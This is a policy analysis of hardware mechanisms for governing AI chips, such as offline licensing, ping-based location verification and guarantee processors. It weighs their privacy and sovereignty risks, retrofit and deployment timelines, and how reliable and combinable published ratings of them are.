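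Applying for a licence can be far more intrusive than the licence itself, because the regulator could ask who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for. Scher and Thiergart note that renewal could depend on the chip reporting its activity, even though a licence could be delivered to an offline chip on a physical drive. A privacy rating for licensing therefore has to specify the conditions for renewal.

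Attested workload reports can be very selective about what they reveal. CNAS describes verification as the user making a claim that another party can check without seeing the underlying data. Protecting both sides is harder when a regulator wants to test a model with secret questions, because the developer cannot see whether the questions are designed to extract the model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests limiting each test's output to a pass or a fail. A thousand tests would then release at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, far less than the roughly 10 gigabytes that a model with 10 billion parameters takes up. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software organisation.

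The privacy of these tests depends on the trusted execution environment. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust. A serious flaw could let the regulator's test program copy the model. Raters should therefore assess what a mechanism reveals in normal use separately from what it could reveal after a breach, since workload reports can reveal very little in normal use but a lot after a breach.

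The guarantee processor creates a privacy risk because it can read everything that goes into or out of the AI chip. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) would never let the processor contact anyone without the owner's permission and review. They acknowledge that another processor with so much access gives attackers another target, and that governments could use it to make mass surveillance more efficient. But they argue that a determined government could carry out much the same surveillance by selling chips only to licensed cloud companies and making them monitor their customers.

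That argument works reasonably well for a government and its own companies. It is less reassuring to a foreign customer, whose government may not want to monitor that customer.

Aarne and Petrie add that the owner would always know what claim it was verifying and could refuse an illegal demand. This right would protect the owner much less if the chip also needed a licence and the regulator renewed licences only for owners who agreed to its demands.

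### Private but easy to switch off

A licence check may reveal almost nothing about a chip or its use and still give one state power over another's computers. Petrie and colleagues describe a licence requirement for general use as "effectively a remote off-switch". If a government stopped renewing the example licence above, the chip would stop after no more than 5.8 days of further use, unless its owner had saved spare licences. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the real authority, whatever the formal rules are.

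With a basic location check, the operator learns where the chip is but cannot stop it. But if the chip has to confirm its location to keep working, the operator could disable a particular chip by ignoring its pings. Anonymous pings would make it harder to single out one owner, so better privacy would also limit the operator's power. However, Petrie and colleagues point out that the operator could refuse to answer anonymous pings.

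Other remedies give up some privacy to reduce a rival state's power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that a state's own chips issue its licences while the rival monitors all communication with those chips. The rival would know about every licence but could not veto any. An attacker might still sabotage the few chips that issue licences, so the state would want backups in secure places.

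### Open designs

One reason to put the guarantee processor outside the AI chip is that outsiders could inspect it more easily. Petrie and Aarne say it could be smaller and simpler than the AI chip, and its makers could publish its design without giving away the chip's trade secrets. Auditors could then scan randomly selected processors and compare them with the published design. A licensing circuit inside a commercial AI chip would be much harder to audit this way, because the chip's maker is unlikely to publish the design of everything around the circuit.

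Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will find a weakness hidden in it, or that a weakness will be fixed once found. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. DES was public from the 1970s, but outsiders could not tell why the agency had changed its tables until around 1990, when they learned that the changes had made it stronger against an attack that was secret when they were made. Researchers showed in 2007 that whoever had chosen the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG might be able to predict its output, but it remained a US standard until 2014.

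Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that designers justify each choice to partners who distrust them. This should help most with software and the processor's logic, which engineers can check mathematically. The enclosure is harder to check, because physical security is a less established science.

Rival blocs could instead build enclosures for each other's chips, since each would want its rival's enclosure to be secure. That wouldn't work for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing function and use it to restrict its rival. Aarne and Petrie suggest using one processor from each side, which raises the overhead from 5% to 10% in their example. Both processors would have to agree, so a faulty or dishonest one could also stop the device.

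### Approval by several governments

Under the firmware-based licensing design, a licence might need signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators, so that stealing one key would not be enough to forge it. Petrie and colleagues distinguish two other arrangements. Accepting a licence from any one of several governments would protect owners from being cut off, while requiring all of them to sign would make it harder for one government to permit something dangerous.

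Suppose there are five governments. In a given year, each has a 10% chance of unfairly withholding its signature and a 10% chance of signing a licence it should refuse. If they act independently, the risks are:

| Signatures needed | Chance that the owner is unfairly cut off | Chance of an improper licence |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.001% | 41% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 41% | 0.001% |

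Requiring three signatures seems a good compromise only if the governments are independent. If three of the five are allies that always act together, each risk rises from 0.9% to 10%. An owner may then have to trust a single alliance even though the scheme includes five governments, which is a problem if the owner is in a rival country.

Rules for the guarantee processor need a similar arrangement. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, every approving state has to sign a firmware update, and each update expires after a fixed time, such as three months, so owners can't keep old rules indefinitely. But one state could then lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update. If it had secretly broken the mechanism on its own chips, the lockout could give it a large advantage.

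Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller number of states extend an existing update. But if one signature is enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly keep the old ones running in its own data centres. If there are three blocs and an extension needs two signatures, any two could withhold theirs until the third gave in. No number of signatures seems to avoid both problems.

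A permanent minimum of allowed uses would limit the damage, because even without a current update the processor could always allow small clusters or approved jobs, such as running a known safe model. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very difficult to include in early versions, partly because nobody could reliably fix a mistake in a permission meant to be permanent. Even with this minimum, a company training the largest models would lose most of what it needed.

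A guarantee processor that only verifies claims requires less trust, since it has no rules for stopping the AI chip. But it would also have to work without mandatory updates, or whoever signed the updates could still turn the chip off. CNAS counts forced updates as an advantage of licensing because they fix security flaws. Without them, some owners would probably leave known flaws in place.

The mechanism that responds to tampering is less of a concern, because Petrie and colleagues propose keeping it separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

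### A third party for location checks

CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, run the landmark servers and the servers that receive reports. A chipmaker running them could have a conflict of interest, since it might have to report its own customers. The firmware-based licensing proposal also advises against letting chipmakers decide who gets a licence, because they might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one. Chipmakers could still deliver licences that a regulator had approved.

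Supporters of location checks sometimes present company control of the data as a privacy safeguard. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says in *The Chip Security Act* that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would limit what officials routinely see. But the group also argues that companies profit from every chip sold, wherever it ends up, which is a good reason not to leave the checking to them. CSET's proposal handles this conflict of interest better.

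Using operators certified by BIS would do little to reassure a foreign customer who distrusts the US government, because BIS would choose which operators to certify and could presumably withdraw the certificate. The operator would also have to record response times honestly. A chip's signature proves which chip replied, but only the server measures how long the reply took, so the chip's owner could not disprove a false time from the signature alone.

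Servers run by different organisations could check one another. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips that must confirm their location to keep working could trust landmark servers from several states, which would also make it harder for one state to disable the chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a critical analysis of the Chip Security Act by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no trusted global network exists yet and that building one would take considerable international coordination.

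### Is it another Clipper chip?

Under the Clipper scheme, which the US government unveiled in 1993, two agencies each held half of the key to every chip's back door. Both agencies belonged to the US executive branch, so splitting the key would have reassured few people who distrusted that government. A licensing key for AI chips would have the same weakness if it were split between two American agencies.

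In August 2025, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* used the Clipper chip as a warning against building controls into AI chips. The company argued that such controls create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that ping-based verification needs no new hardware, cannot read what the chip is computing, and would be a transparent process run by companies instead of a classified government programme. The group adds that a ping would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles and could not stop it from working, and that the bill rules out kill switches.

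The second reason is the most important, and it is convincing for location checks because a ping contains none of the user's data, whereas Clipper threatened the content of private messages. Offline licensing doesn't expose user data either. Workload reports and guarantee processors are more like Clipper because they handle private data, although neither has to give a government a key to read it.

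However, licensing would let a government shut down a device. Clipper let officials read messages but was not designed to give them that power.

NVIDIA's warning about single points of failure also applies to licensing. A thief with the licence key could unlock chips that should be off, but could not use it to stop chips that already had valid licences. An attacker who disabled the licensing authority's computers could stop every chip whose licences ran out before the authority recovered. A guarantee processor with mandatory updates has a similar weakness. If a landmark server fails, the regulator loses some evidence but the chips keep working. CSIS warns that location checks can still give attackers a new way in, so the software needs careful testing.

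NVIDIA distinguishes hardware controls from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature. The Action Fund replies that the chip's owner would control the location software too. If the law requires location checks, that is only partly true, because an owner who turned the software off would have to explain why. NVIDIA's position is also less clear now that it requires some foreign cloud companies to run its location tool.

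Not all supporters of hardware mechanisms reject the comparison to Clipper. CNAS uses it as an example of bad design and Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones, as an example of good design. But a buyer could reasonably trust a module that protects its owner and still refuse an equally well-engineered one that works against its owner.

Clipper may be most relevant as a warning that buyers could turn to other suppliers. According to Discourse Magazine, the Clinton administration planned to use export controls to press manufacturers into installing it. CNAS also proposes using export controls as leverage, but as a reward, by relaxing restrictions on chips with better security features. CSIS notes that European and Asian firms sold alternatives to Clipper by promising privacy and independence from the US government. It compares this to the more recent case of the F-35 fighter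 jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of American control through its software. The F-35 comparison suits licensing better than location checks, since a country buying a fighter mainly fears that someone else could stop it from flying.

### The dispute over the H20

China raised both concerns on 31 July 2025, when its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator worried someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that Nvidia had to provide an explanation and supporting documents. The regulator's statement, which TRT World (2025) quotes, referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claimed that American experts had revealed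 that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies were mature.

Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors, but the denial is difficult to verify because the chip's design is secret. Proposals in Washington had already given the regulator a reason to ask about back doors. A guarantee processor with an open design would make part of the system easier to verify, but the design of the AI chip beside it would still be secret.

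The allegations of spying and remote shutdown need different answers. The Action Fund describes the data as coarse and held by companies, which answers the fear of spying fairly well if the software does only what its makers claim. A hidden shutdown function would let a foreign state stop Chinese computers without warning, and an openly declared licensing scheme would give it much the same power with more notice. A location check alone would not give it that power if the ping cannot affect the chip.

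CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, called for less intrusive methods than "hardware surveillance" and cited trackers in shipments as evidence that enforcement does not need such surveillance. Trackers could follow chips in transit, where pings provide little information, but a smuggler who finds one can throw it away. If officials hide the trackers, the buyer knows less about the surveillance than it would with a declared ping.

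A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai objects that if location checks became a condition for an export licence exemption, servers at research institutions in Europe or Asia could come within reach of American regulators. A company could lose its exemption and face further legal liability if a chip was outside its approved location. Coarse location data would not remove this problem, because an estimate that is 50 miles off can still show that a server is in the wrong country.

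## Can existing chips be upgraded, and how long would deployment take?

A rule that covers only new chips has no effect on the ones already in data centres. Whether older chips can receive a mechanism, and how soon new ones could have it, depends mostly on what engineers have to change. There are three routes:

- Software or firmware updates change the code that a chip runs, so they can reach chips that customers already own.
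- Changes to the board or enclosure add a security component beside the AI chip or a sealed case around it. Technicians could fit these to some existing servers.
- New silicon puts the mechanism into the AI chip's own circuits, so only chips made after the redesign have it.

An update can add a basic location check to existing chips, but a guarantee processor needs a new enclosure and an embedded off-switch needs new silicon. Offline licensing could start as an update and later be built into the silicon.

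### Licensing by firmware update

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version of offline licensing that a chipmaker could deliver as an update. When the chip starts, it searches its memory for an unused licence. The licence must name that chip, have a higher number than any licence the chip has used, and carry the regulator's signature. If the licence passes these checks, the chip records the number and adds the allowance to its meter.

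The chip must verify its firmware, block a return to older versions (rollback protection), and have secure memory for its identity and the numbers of used licences. Petrie infers from Nvidia's public product brief that the H100 has all three features.

Rollback protection relies on a counter that can only go up. The chip refuses any firmware with a version number below the counter, so the owner has to raise the counter when installing the licensing update to block the old firmware. Petrie suggests that the chip then report the new value in a signed statement, because otherwise a regulator could not be sure that the old firmware no longer works.

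Even with this protection, one bad release could leave some chips open to misuse long after it is fixed. Suppose version 8 of the firmware has a flaw that lets the owner skip the licence check, and version 9 fixes it. A chip whose counter is still at 7 will accept version 8 indefinitely. Nvidia made a similar mistake in March 2021, when it released a test driver that removed the limit it had placed on cryptocurrency mining with one of its gaming cards.

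A chip could also run out of secure memory for recording licences. Petrie would record them in eFuses, which a chip can blow but never restore, and guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds free. If each licence used one fuse and 50 were available, each licence would have to last more than 36 days to cover five years. The chip also loses what is left of its licence whenever it is switched off, so 50 restarts would use up the fuses however long the licences lasted. Petrie alternatively suggests that the chip request a new authorisation at every restart. This saves memory, but the chip can't start until the regulator replies.

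Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. In the best case, both new chips and those already sold could have the firmware within 12 months. Petrie compares the work with Nvidia's mining limits and expects licensing to be simpler, because the chip does not have to detect what kind of job it is running. But Petrie was working from public documents, which contain little about how an AI chip's firmware is organised.

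Those 12 months would have ended in April 2025 if work had begun when the paper appeared. In December 2025, Nvidia said its chips had no feature that would let anyone disable them remotely, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Nvidia had therefore not adopted licensing. Petrie's estimate assumed that a chipmaker and a regulator would decide to go ahead, so it could still be right, but the engineering time may be only a small part of the wait.

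### Who would install the update?

Chips already sold work without the update, so owners need a reason to install it. Petrie suggests requiring it by law if possible. Otherwise, BIS could make the update a condition of easier approval for future purchases, and chipmakers could make it a condition of the warranty.

These incentives could work well on a cloud company that buys more chips every year. Someone who bought smuggled chips through a shell company probably has no valid warranty or good standing with BIS to lose. The update would therefore mostly reach owners who were already cooperating, unless Nvidia found a way to make the old firmware less useful.

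New chips are easier, since the manufacturer can install the firmware and raise the counter before shipping them. Smugglers who later diverted those chips would need licences to keep using them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends supplementing export controls with features that limit a chip when it is in an unauthorised area, but expects these only to reduce the number of working smuggled chips.

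### Changing the board or the enclosure

According to the product brief that Petrie quotes, the H100 has a device separate from the main processor that authenticates the processor's firmware before allowing it to start. A chipmaker might be able to have a device like this check licences too, without redesigning the AI chip. An attacker could probably reach a component on the board more easily than a circuit inside the chip, so the device would need its own protection.

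This route should be slower than a firmware update but faster than new silicon. Ansari says Petrie and colleagues recommend using an existing open-source design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, for a guarantee processor's root of trust. CNAS suggests that university and commercial laboratories outside the chip companies could develop tamper-proof enclosures. That work could go on while chipmakers improve the chips.

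Fitting the new parts to existing servers would be a large job. A data centre with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If one team could convert five servers a day, 20 teams would need 125 working days, and each server would be out of use during its conversion. Before sealing the chips in, technicians would also have to check that nobody had altered them, since an enclosure protects a chip only from later tampering.

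Most owners would therefore do better to put the enclosure on new servers, even if the AI chips inside had an older design. Retrofitting might still be worthwhile under a treaty that covered a few very large data centres, because inspectors would be visiting them anyway.

### New silicon

CNAS proposes putting a hardened security module in every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware and, where required, its licence were up to date. Current chips have some of the components, and CNAS expects that most of the missing ones could be added with moderate effort. Protecting the module from physical attack is harder, and CNAS estimated in January 2024 that this would take leading firms between 18 months and four years.

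According to Ansari, the same CNAS study estimates that the chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. The whole process would then take five and a half to eight years. If chipmakers began in December 2026, they would finish developing the module between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Ansari also applies this timetable to other mechanisms that treaties would need, including cryptographic proof-of-training. That is probably too optimistic. Chipmakers know how to build a security module and have to make it tougher, so four years of engineering may be enough. But researchers have yet to find a provably secure way to check how a developer trained a model, and they may still not have one by then.

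Installing the security features before deciding how to use them is one way to shorten the wait. CNAS notes that governments don't have to activate a mechanism as soon as it is in the chips. If the United States required the module in 2028 but did not agree on a treaty until 2032, four years' worth of chips would be ready for it. However, buyers would have to accept chips with a dormant licensing function and no firm promise about when it would be activated.

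Here is how the three routes compare:

| Route | Can it reach chips already sold? | Time to develop | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software or firmware | Yes, if the chip has the right security features and the owner cooperates | About six months for robust licensing firmware, by Petrie's estimate | Owners who refuse the update |
| Board or enclosure | Sometimes, with technicians on site | Probably between the other two | Cooling, repairs and the labour of conversion |
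| New silicon | No | 18 months to four years, by CNAS's estimate | Physical security, then the time it takes for new chips to spread |

### How quickly would new chips take over?

The total amount of computing power in the world is growing quickly, so new chips can account for most of it within a few years even if nobody discards an old one. Suppose that the total doubles every D months and that every new chip has the mechanism from a certain date. After t months, the total is 2^(t/D) times what it was at the start, while the old chips provide the same amount as before. The share without the mechanism is therefore:

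Uncovered share = 2^(−t/D)

The result depends heavily on the rate of growth:

| Doubling time (D) | Uncovered after 12 months | After 24 months | After 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 months | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| 6 months | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

Four years would be plenty of time for wide deployment if computing power doubled every ten months, but if it doubled every two years, a quarter of it would still be uncovered. The uncovered share should fall somewhat faster than the formula predicts, because the formula ignores old chips that break or that owners replace.

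Ansari gives a doubling time of about six months for the computing power used to train the leading models. This differs from D because the largest training runs can grow faster than the world's total supply if developers put a larger share of their chips into each run, so the six-month row is probably too optimistic about coverage. The figure is more useful for judging how soon old chips become too weak to compete. If the trend continues for 48 months, the leading training run will use 256 times as much computing power as today's, and a group of old chips that can just manage today's leading run will provide 0.4% of what is needed.

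However, the old chips remain as capable as before. If an older chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, 10,000 of them can reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, even if old chips make up only 4% of the world's computing power. Better algorithms would let them train more capable models with the same number of operations. Covering 96% of computing power may therefore be enough for a rule about who leads in AI, but not for a rule that nobody may exceed a fixed limit.

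A late start also leaves more chips without the mechanism in circulation. If computing power doubles every ten months, it grows eightfold in the 30 months between the short and long ends of CNAS's development estimate, so starting at the long end would leave eight times as much of it permanently without the mechanism. The percentages in the table would be the same either way, because the table starts on the day the new chips arrive.

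The assumption that every new chip has the mechanism may matter more than either date. If some manufacturers do not take part, and chips with the mechanism supply only 80% of new computing power, 23% of total computing power is still uncovered after 48 months with a ten-month doubling time, instead of 4%. The uncovered share cannot fall below 20% while those manufacturers keep the same market share and old chips remain in use. After 48 months, persuading another manufacturer to join would reduce the uncovered share more than waiting another four years.

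### Was location checking really ready?

Past forecasts are easier to test for location checks than for licensing, because Nvidia eventually released some form of location checking. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who had designed computer chips as a physicist, said the technology to track AI chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that independent technical experts agreed. Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them.

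Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google was already tracking its own AI chips across its data centres. This showed that tracking could work on a large scale, but Google owns the chips and runs the buildings, so it has little reason to defeat the system, whereas a smuggler would try to.

Seven months later, in December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software for delay-based location checks, which could indicate the country a chip was in. The software was generally available by 13 May 2026, when Converge Digest published *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). About a year after Foster's claim, any owner of a supported chip could request it. Foster was right that a basic version did not need new chips.

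The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, and in March 2026 it called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Untested" is fair if it means nobody had tried the system against determined smugglers. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend because the bill as drafted would accept facility inspections or company attestations as well as pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia says it already checks customers' sites after shipment, so at least one of those options was feasible.

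Foster then told MIT Technology Review, in an article published on 12 November 2026, that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed with him. He recalled that their reaction in discussions of the technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they "never put anything in writing", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

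Foster's account is weak evidence by itself because he cosponsored the bill and is recalling private conversations. It is believable mainly because Nvidia had already released software that does part of the job. But even if Foster remembers the words exactly, an engineer who said "of course we can do this" may have meant a check that works for honest owners, not one that a smuggler couldn't fool. The industry association may have had the harder version in mind, so the two sides could disagree about feasibility while agreeing on the technical facts.

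Foster also said in 2025 that preventing unlicensed chips from starting would be more complex than checking their location. Newsroom America reports that he now plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, which would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Petrie's estimate has not yet been properly tested, but it may be if the bill passes.

### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia's software, Fleet Intelligence, is free and is mainly meant to help owners manage large numbers of chips. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each computer with the chips. The agent sends Nvidia's cloud service information about power use, temperature, workload, memory, connections and errors. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it cannot change the computer's settings, and has published its source code so that outsiders can check what it collects.

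Remote attestation, which runs daily or on demand, is the most useful part for governance. The chip signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. This makes it much harder for an owner to report a chip that doesn't exist or hide altered firmware.

Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of data-centre chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), but attestation works only on the last two. The owner of an H100, which is a Hopper chip, can therefore monitor it with the software but cannot use the software to prove that it is genuine. An Nvidia official told Reuters in 2025 that Blackwell had more security features for attestation than the earlier chips, and that Nvidia was examining options for the earlier ones.

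A chip's listed features may not be enough for it to support a governance mechanism, which complicates plans to retrofit the H100. Ansari lists remote attestation among the H100's features, and Petrie's licensing design would ideally use it, but Nvidia's own tool does not support remote attestation on that chip. The cause could be a hardware limit or a lack of investment.

Nvidia's technical description covers maintenance in much more detail than location. Its dashboard can group computers by the site where the customer enrolled them, but a dishonest customer could enrol a computer at the wrong site, so an auditor would also want Nvidia's timing measurements. The Star quotes Nvidia's official as saying only that the location estimate would be on par with those of other internet-based services. Those services can usually identify the country, but they were not designed to catch someone who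 is hiding, which a check for export enforcement would have to do.

### Who is covered so far?

Fleet Intelligence was optional when Nvidia announced it, and it shows only computers on which the customer has installed and enrolled the software agent, so a smuggler could choose not to install it. If a covered chip turned up in China, Nvidia could not use the software to switch it off, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* suggests that the data could help the company work out how the chip got there.

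On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The company has not said how many of its chips are in use, so the exact share is unknown, but it must be small because Nvidia's own cloud service alone has hundreds of thousands. Tavenner cites an estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 that is more than four times the 100,000 figure.

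If the software spread from almost no chips to 100,000 in the six and a half months after its general release, it reached about 15,000 more chips a month. At that pace, it would take another five years to reach a million. The true pace was probably slower, since some customers had the software before the release.

Nvidia's plan to require cloud companies outside the United States to use the software should speed this up. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that Nvidia's new compliance measures particularly affect its partners in Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Those are sensible places to start because smugglers have often used the region. Cloud companies there that want to keep buying Nvidia's chips also have a strong reason to cooperate, unlike buyers of smuggled chips.

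But Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chip it covers, or what happens to a company that declines. For retrofitting, the chip generations covered matter most. If the requirement includes Hopper chips, it will reach more of the chips already in use, but without attestation. If it covers only Blackwell and later chips, it will provide better evidence but exclude older chips.

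## Can the ratings be trusted and combined into a ranking?

Most published ratings of these mechanisms come from small groups of people who have read much of the same literature. The ratings may still be right, but anyone who wants to combine them needs to know how reliable each one is.

### One author's reading

Ansari says the 20 readiness grades are the author's own assessment of published work, made without formal expert elicitation (a structured way of collecting experts' judgements) or independent review. Ansari took figures such as transistor counts and development times from other papers without verifying them. Some grades could also be too low, because chipmakers and intelligence agencies may have made progress that they have not published.

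The grades also leave out cost. Ansari did not assess how much chip area, power use or manufacturing complexity each mechanism would add, so a mechanism graded "near-term" could still be too expensive for a chipmaker.

Ansari gives attested workload reports two incompatible grades. The feasibility table puts them under "requires R&D", but the discussion of domestic regulation counts them among tools that are already deployable or near-term. Each grade could be right for a different version. Chips with trusted execution environments are already on sale, but proving what thousands of chips did during a training run is much harder. Ansari grades the commercial and governance-grade versions of remote attestation separately, and doing the same for workload reports would have avoided the conflict.

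Ansari gives only remote disablement a separate grade for political feasibility, rating it "requires R&D" technically but "speculative" politically because of the objection to foreign control. An embedded off-switch raises the same objection, and Ansari's discussion of sovereignty covers enforcement built into hardware. But Ansari gives the off-switch only a technical grade and rates it a strong fit for a treaty, while remote disablement gets a single plus. Someone comparing the two rows might wrongly conclude that states would accept one and reject the other.

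### How far do raters agree?

A simple way to test a rating is to have someone else repeat it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) did this for seven mechanisms chosen at random from a different set of 20, which govern AI models in use rather than chips. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one grade on the other two, where the second rater was more cautious.

That is 71% agreement, but two people who guessed would sometimes agree as well. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

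Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ansari reports a kappa of 0.53, which implies that the raters would have agreed about 39% of the time by chance. A weighted version, which treats a one-grade difference as a smaller disagreement than a two-grade one, gives 0.74. By the usual convention, 0.53 is "moderate" agreement and 0.74 is "substantial", so the label depends on the formula. Ansari cautions against relying on either number, and the sample is small. Five matches out of seven are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 36% to 92%.

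Ansari did not run this check on the hardware grades, and its result does not apply to them. The companion paper defines the grades differently, although it describes its scale as identical. In that paper, "Currently deployable" means that the underlying commercial technology is in use, even if the governance mechanism is incomplete, and "Requires R&D" has a timescale of roughly 5 to 10 years. For several hardware mechanisms graded "Requires R&D", Ansari uses a CNAS development estimate that is shorter than that, unless it includes the years needed for deployment.

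Using more raters helps, but the 13 in RAND's workshop were too few to separate closely rated options. If experts as a whole were evenly divided between two options, 13 of them picked at random would split 8 to 5 or more unevenly about 58% of the time.

The choice of experts can also bias the ratings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* asked interviewees whether it had miscategorised what any mechanism could do or how reliable it was, which was a sensible way to catch mistakes in a draft. But the researchers found interviewees through their professional networks, among people whose papers they had reviewed, and through recommendations from earlier interviewees. Some may have been judging their own proposals, and people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do.

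Studies can also disagree about nearly the same method. Avellar gives a "high" effectiveness rating to random return requests, which require an owner to send back particular chips at short notice. CSET rejected mail-in inspections as not secure enough. The disagreement probably comes from the studies' different goals, since returning a chip is better evidence of possession than of location.

### When agreement is only repetition

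Several reports can give the same number because they took it from the same source. CNAS presented its development time as its own estimate, on the condition that leading firms put in "involved technical effort". Ansari then applied that estimate to four mechanisms, including the guarantee processor, so the two papers provide only one estimate between them.

Scher and Thiergart expect new chips with stronger security to take two to five years, including the time for those chips to spread. Ansari's timetable, which builds on CNAS's estimate, takes at least five and a half years, so the ranges do not overlap. Scher and Thiergart suggest one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers. They may have had a lower standard of security or narrower deployment in mind. Either way, a guarantee processor's score for speed could depend mainly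 on which paper the rater had read.

O'Gara and colleagues listed protection against tampering, privacy, cost, operational impact and lead time as needing further investigation. These are most of the criteria that a scorecard rates, so a precise score for any of them may be a guess about a question that specialists have left open.

### One set of scores, two winners

Suppose the individual ratings were reliable. A policymaker would still need a way to combine them, and the usual choice is a weighted sum. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, describes this as the standard model for comparing options that have to meet several conflicting objectives:

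Overall value = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

The scores below are invented for illustration and run from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. Each set of weights adds up to 1. One set suits an official who wants something cheap and quick, and the other suits a treaty negotiator who is worried about cheating.

| Criterion | Location verification | Guarantee processor | Official's weights | Negotiator's weights |
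|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Low cost | 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Privacy and trust | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Speed | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With the official's weights, location verification wins easily:

Location verification: (0.2 × 2) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.1 × 4) + (0.4 × 5) = 4.3

Guarantee processor: (0.2 × 5) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.1 × 4) + (0.4 × 1) = 2.4

With the negotiator's weights, the guarantee processor scores higher, 4.1 to 3.0. The official and the negotiator agree on how each mechanism rates on every property and differ only in how much weight they give each property.

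Equal weights would put location verification ahead by 4.0 to 3.0, but this would not settle the dispute. Treating one point of speed as worth exactly as much as one point of robustness is as much a judgement as choosing either of the other two sets of weights.

The Government Analysis Function recommends that subject experts estimate how each option performs, and that the people responsible for the decision say how much they value that performance. An engineer can estimate the cost of breaking into an enclosure, for example, but has no special authority to decide how much privacy a country should give up for a treaty. If one researcher supplies both the scores and the weights, readers can't easily tell which they disagree with.

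The guide also recommends swing weighting, in which people weight each criterion by how much they would gain by moving from the worst performance to the best on it. It warns against setting weights by how important the criteria sound. Speed deserves a large weight if one mechanism is available now and another is eight years away. It deserves little weight when comparing the methods on Avellar's list, which could all be in place within about a year. Giving speed a weight of 0.4 there, simply because the problem is urgent, would put much of the total weight on a criterion that barely distinguishes the options.

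### Treating grades as quantities

A weighted sum makes sense only if equal differences between scores represent equal differences in value. If a rater uses 2 for "weak" and 5 for "strong", the order may be clear, but moving from 2 to 3 may not be as valuable as moving from 4 to 5. The Government Analysis Function says that scores must measure strength of preference before anyone weights them. In its example of a crisis response service, an increase from 80 to 100 calls per hour is worth 50 points, while an increase from 180 to 200 is worth only about 10.

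Uneven gaps between grades can change which mechanism ranks first, even if the order of the grades and the mechanisms themselves stay the same. If robustness has a weight of 0.4 and each of the other criteria 0.2, location verification leads the guarantee processor by 3.6 to 3.4. But if a robustness grade of 2 is barely better than a 1, because an attacker could defeat either mechanism cheaply, the 2 might really be worth 1.2 points. Location verification would then fall to 3.28, and the guarantee processor would rank first.

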